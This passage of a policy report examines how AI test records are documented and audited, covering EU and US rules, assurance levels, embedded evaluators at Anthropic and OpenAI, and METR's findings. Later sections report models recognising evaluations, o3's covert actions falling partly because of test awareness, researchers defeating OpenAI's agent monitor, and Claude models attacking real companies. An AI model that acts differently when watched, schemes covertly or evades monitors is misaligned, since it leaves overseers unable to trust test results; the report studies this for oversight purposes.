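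Good evidence supports this worry, including NIST's decision to leave whole systems out of its documentation draft. If a law had required one particular benchmark and grader in 2024, developers might still be reporting scores that nobody could use.

The other objection is the burden on small firms, which need as many hours as large ones to grade replies by hand but have far fewer staff to do it. In response, the European Commission's 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal extended simplified documentation from small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones, and the amended Act includes this change. Firms spend less time writing as a result, but they still have to run the tests.

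However, the industry groups don't oppose common rules in general. Both want NIST to make red teaming a central part of the standard instead of putting it in an appendix, and both want a shared scheme for rating severity. Their letters have the same date and nearly the same recommendations, so they are probably not independent opinions. TechNet also asks for a library of mathematically defined metrics for organisations to choose from. It argues that this would make results comparable and help developers build tools that reduce the cost of testing.

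That is a strong argument for common rules, and it comes from an industry group. Each company that defines its own attack success rate pays to develop it, yet its customers can't compare the result with anyone else's. The three model reports that Reed and colleagues scored also suggest that voluntary reporting leaves large gaps, even at relatively open companies. But a library of formulas wouldn't be enough to make results comparable, because they also depend on the grader and the number of attempts.

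TechNet's proposal to adapt CVSS for rating severity has a similar weakness, because people already apply CVSS inconsistently to ordinary software flaws. A common scale would give companies a shared vocabulary, but it wouldn't make their ratings agree without worked examples and training.

Making law depend on unfinished standards is another danger, as the EU's experience shows. The same European Commission proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, but the final law sets fixed dates. Companies can plan for those dates, though some standards may not be ready by then.

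The best approach is to standardise what a report must disclose and leave the choice of test open for now. Regulators could require every published rate to come with its denominator, the number of attempts, the grader's measured error and a confidence interval. This would take little extra work, because a competent team already has these figures, and the rule would remain useful when the tests change. Regulators need more evidence about what works before they set rules on which attacks to try or which benchmark to run. They should add those rules one field at a time, starting where a bad test could do the most harm.

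### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is bound | Records it calls for | Retention | Who may see them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Test procedures, metrics, test logs, signed test reports; no playbook by name | 10 years after market launch | National authorities; notified bodies where involved | Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
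| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Developers of general-purpose models; evaluation details only for systemic risk | Evaluation strategy, metrics, results, adversarial testing | 10 years, by the EU representative of a non-EU developer | AI Office; national authorities | In force; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Model Report under the EU code | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Evaluation report with sample outputs | No period in the Model Report measures | AI Office | In use; the code is voluntary |
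| OMB M-25-21 | US federal agencies with high-impact AI | Pre-deployment testing, risk plans, impact assessment | General federal records rules | The agency and OMB | Compliance deadline passed in April 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Public framework and summary of risk assessments | 5 years for unredacted information | The public; state officials for some summaries | Took effect 1 January 2026 |
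| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers | Similar to SB 53; the replication duty appears to be gone | Similar to SB 53 | The public; state officials | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose certification | Documented verification and validation, risk assessments, audits | The organisation decides | Certifier; others by agreement | Published; voluntary |
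| ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 | Organisations that adopt it | Test plan, logs, incident and completion reports | No general period | Whoever the organisation or contract allows | Published; voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Organisations that adopt it | Guidance on testing AI; a part on red teaming | No general period | Whoever the organisation or contract allows | Part 2 published in 2025; red-teaming part still in development that year |
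| NIST zero drafts | Nobody | Public model and dataset documentation; a general testing framework | None | The public, for the documentation draft | Documentation: public draft; testing: outline at the last update, 30 July |

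## How auditors check the records, and what the records cannot show

Authorities can demand test records, but the records are of little use until someone competent has checked them. An auditor has to find out whether the records exist, whether they are accurate, and whether they support the conclusion the organisation draws from them, because even accurate records may not support it.

The non-profit evaluator METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are acceptably safe. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported a separate conclusion that the same model posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR explains in an updated version of the review that the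 model had scored too high on most of the autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. An auditor could have confirmed that all 16 replies were on file and correctly counted, but that would not have strengthened the argument.

### An audit of the benefits office

Suppose the city sends an auditor to the benefits office in late April, a month after the office opened its assistant to all claimants.

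The auditor and the office first agree in writing which claims the audit covers, what access the auditor gets, what counts as a serious shortcoming, and who may publish the result. They do this before the auditor sees any scores, for the same reason that a test team fixes its pass mark early. The auditor's access largely determines what the audit can find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument, but they cannot tell whether a transcript is missing.

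Next, the auditor chooses which claims to check. The office's evaluation report contains only 25 claims about results, so the auditor can trace all of them. If a large developer published a thousand numbers, an auditor would check every number the decision depends on and a random sample of the rest. If 5% of the remaining numbers were wrong, a random sample of 60 would include at least one error about 95% of the time.

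The auditor then follows each claim back to its run records and reads some of the transcripts. CLM-04, the claim that the assistant met the privacy requirement, depends on RUN-325, in which two readers found no disclosures in 600 replies. The plan allowed one disclosure, so if the readers had missed two, the assistant should have failed. An auditor who reread 100 replies at random would have only a 31% chance of finding at least one of them. Raising that to 95% would mean reading 466 replies, which is about two days' work. Searching the replies with a program is quicker. Every claimant in the test system is invented, so the auditor has a complete list of their names, addresses and bank details, and the program can check all 600 replies for them. The auditor can keep the manual reading for disclosures a search would miss, such as "your neighbour at number 12 has the same surname".

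The auditor next repeats some of the tests. If 100 fresh attempts produce no disclosures, the upper bound on the disclosure rate is about 3%, which is too high to confirm the office's claim of a rate below 1%. The repeated tests would still expose a gross misstatement, because a true rate of 5% would almost certainly produce at least one disclosure in 100 attempts. Luckily, the auditor can still test the same model, which the vendor will replace on 4 May.

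The auditor interviews the testers without their managers present. The auditor can ask which result surprised them, which test they wanted to run but didn't, and whether anyone asked them to stop a run early. The auditor uses the answers to decide where to look for omitted results, which are the hardest to find because nothing in the report points to them.

Run numbers can also help the auditor find failed tests that were not reported. The office's software issued 12 numbers between RUN-311, which failed, and RUN-324, the retest of the fix. One of the 12 is RUN-318, the test of payment dates. The other 11 may well be tests of other requirements, but the auditor should see them all, because one could be another failed attempt at the privacy test. The auditor should also compare the logs with a record that the testers don't control, such as the vendor's bill. If the logs contain 3,000 conversations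 and the vendor charged for 4,500, somebody needs to explain the difference.

Finally, the auditor grades the shortcomings by their effect on the decision:

| Shortcoming | Effect | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| An approval has no date, but an email supplies one | None | Minor |
| The two readers graded replies together instead of separately | They may have repeated each other's mistakes; regrade a sample | Significant |
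| The report omits a failed run on the launch configuration | The claim can't stand until the office explains the run | Serious |
| The transcripts behind a claim are missing | The auditor can't give an opinion on the claim | No conclusion |

Auditors are often tempted to treat the last row as a pass, because they found nothing wrong. They found nothing to check.

### Levels of assurance

An audit of a company that develops leading models is a much larger job. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts verify such companies' safety and security claims, with deep but secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also cover the company as a whole, because a model can cause harm inside the company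 even if it is never released.

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, take fewer statements on trust, and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
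| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A company that set out to deceive its auditors might therefore succeed at any level below the top one. The benefits office's auditor could also be deceived, because the vendor's bill would show extra runs on the office's account but not runs on someone else's.

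Under the proposal, auditors follow a standard process but choose their own methods, and they can widen the scope when they find a problem. They can set their own metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's. The company gets a structured opportunity to correct factual errors but has no influence over the conclusions. The auditors then write a report in a standard format that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The board receives the full version, and the public may receive a redacted one. Each conclusion comes with its assumptions and expires automatically when one of them stops being true.

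Brundage and colleagues want both criteria that companies can't game and auditors who can follow a lead, but these aims are in tension. As in a test plan, an auditor can meet both by registering the criteria for the company's main claims in advance and reserving some hours for loosely structured red teaming. An audit limited to registered criteria would have missed the planted phone number in RT-019, the electricity supplier's second finding, but an auditor needs such criteria to support any claim about a rate.

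Staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper, and these organisations would get more work if companies adopted its proposal. To its credit, the paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two arrangements announced in autumn 2026 go some way towards AAL-2. In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members with company equipment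 and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication. These terms improve on those for Jurkovic and colleagues' review, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely, although it made no redactions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each has its own agreement. The details below come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the companies' statements at length.

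| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk assessments, starting with how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Apollo: whether models subvert oversight. METR: misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly the monitoring systems. Transluce: the quality of alignment tests. Goodfire: models' internal workings during training |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Agreed for each assessment; Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's |
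| Time | Over eleven weeks for the first assessment | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Talking to staff | About fifteen interviews | Apollo: pre-approved staff; it must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models; Apollo needs confirmation of what staff tell it |
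| Disclosing the limits | METR can state whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

Apollo has an unusual rule about conversations. If an OpenAI engineer mentions, for example, that the company dropped a test after a bad result, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and an auditor should look for documents behind anything an employee says anyway. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most useful for finding omitted results.

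In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise, and that conclusion seems right.

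Transluce's restriction on internal-only models is serious because the most capable models are often internal for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Transluce will also publish which access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Every auditor should do the same, because this shows readers what the audit did not test.

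### What METR found and what Anthropic redacted

In published results from its work at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Its main measurement, based on an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

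In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The review also shows how an accurate sentence can mislead. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave details that readers of the public version could not have known. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company said the true figure could plausibly exceed two, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators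 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help competitors move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and METR includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

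### Money and independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this trust is misplaced because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

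The point about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR has at least disagreed with Anthropic in public about the warning threshold and disclosed how much the company redacted. This is real but limited evidence of independence, because neither finding appears to have stopped Anthropic from launching a product, and nobody knows how the arrangement would hold up if a finding did.

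METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it did get free use of the models. METR says on its website that it is funded by donations, and its *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. It still depends on AI companies for access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also sells help with adopting AI, so it would lose business if its evaluators frightened customers away. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work, since its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than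 $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Brundage and colleagues suggest compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Nobody has yet settled who should pay the auditors. This question is easier for the benefits office, because the city can appoint and pay the auditor without asking the vendor.

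Companies reasonably worry that an auditor with deep access becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### Forms that teach nobody anything

Even an independent auditor with full access may find only that a team filled in its forms correctly. Marks, who has spent much of his career on technology risk assessments, warns that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer et al., 2024) makes the same criticism of red teaming. It found that red-teaming exercises differed widely in their purpose, their conditions and the decisions they informed, and it argues that offering red teaming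 as the answer to every risk verges on security theatre.

Audits can make this worse, because a team that expects an auditor will write its records for the auditor. The best response is for the auditor to ask what the organisation delayed, fixed or cancelled as a result of its last ten evaluations. The electricity supplier could point to its account tool, which it rebuilt after RT-014. If none of the ten evaluations led to a change, either the systems were very good or the tests were only for show, and the auditor should ask the testers what they would have done if the results had been bad.

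### Careful tests of the wrong thing

Tests can also measure something other than what a team needs to know. METR's estimate of 1.9 came from comparing Anthropic's recent models with its older ones. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Two possible explanations are that the earlier scores understated Anthropic's progress and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. More complete logs wouldn't resolve the uncertainty, because it concerns what the index measures.

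Good records let outsiders dispute a conclusion. METR knew that Anthropic's conclusion rested on a survey of 16 staff, so it could object to that survey. If Anthropic had reported only that "internal evidence" indicated low risk, an outsider would have had no specific evidence to challenge.

Once a system is deployed, auditors can also check a test more directly by comparing its results with the system's performance in use. The supplier's chatbot scored 96.8% on its billing questions. A few weeks after launch, staff could pick 200 real conversations at random and work out the right answers by hand. If the chatbot got only 88% of them right, the test was measuring something other than accuracy for customers, however well the team had documented it. This check doesn't work for catastrophic risks, because the aim is to prevent the outcome, so the case for a test's validity has to be made beforehand.

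### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it can distinguish a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from evaluations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have improved greatly since, so the leading models of late 2026 are probably better at recognizing evaluations.

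A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect the results. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which ran the study with OpenAI, lists evaluation awareness among the reasons that testing only the final version of a model isn't enough.

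Models can also mistake a real setting for a simulation, which is partly why Claude models attacked real companies in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents. A tester therefore can't assume that a model's guess about its situation is correct, even though the guess may influence what the model does.

A run record should note:

- how often the model mentioned being in a test, and who or what counted the mentions
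- the failure rate with and without such mentions
- whether the testers could read the model's full reasoning, a summary or none of it
- which signs of a test they removed, and what changed when they did
- how the results compare with a sample of real use.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20 of 1,000 test runs (2%). In 400 of the runs it mentions being in a test, and it breaks the rule in 2 of those (0.5%). In the other 600 runs it breaks the rule 18 times (3%). The 3% is probably a better guide to real use than the 2%, but it could still be too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The difference between the two groups also might not come from awareness, since an artificial scenario may be both easy to recognise and easy to pass. Testers can check this by rerunning the same scenarios without the details that reveal the test.

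This matters most for tests of deliberate misbehaviour. It matters less for the supplier, but the supplier should still give its invented customers ordinary names and addresses instead of "Test Customer 7, 1 Example Street".

As models improve, it gets harder to remove the clues that a test is staged. This strengthens the case for also watching models in training and real use. Apollo Research claims that testing the final version could not have caught the failure behind OpenAI's 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the failure arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in promoting that conclusion, but the timing of the failure supports it.

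### Whether documentation changes outcomes

There is little direct evidence that documentation duties make AI systems safer, and the closest evidence concerns outside inspection. In 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began, but it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have planned this change anyway, and the case is better evidence for the value of hostile testing than of documentation.

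Medicine has better data on the effect of registering outcomes in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of those published before 2000, 17 of 30 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things also changed, including the quality of the ordinary care that new treatments had to beat. The comparison still applies fairly well to pass marks for AI, since a developer can rerun a benchmark in an afternoon and has far more chances to pick a flattering result than a researcher running a clinical trial. It applies less well to safety, because fewer favourable results don't show that patients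 became any safer.

Registration also needs someone to read the registered plan. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their plans and found that 58 had misreported their outcomes, by dropping planned ones or adding new ones without saying so. The journals had promised to enforce good reporting. AI developers have no editors to enforce it, so registration alone would probably achieve less for them.

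Surgical checklists are the closest comparison for the worry about box-ticking. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. After Ontario introduced checklists province-wide, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that deaths in 101 hospitals went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain. The hospitals had reported very high compliance, but Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued that the checklists most likely failed because many teams hadn't really used them.

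The analogy is imperfect because a surgical checklist prompts people to act during an operation, whereas an evaluation report comes after the tests. If anything, that should make reports easier to fill in without thinking. An auditor of the benefits office should therefore spend a morning watching the testers run the privacy test, as well as counting the signatures on the forms.
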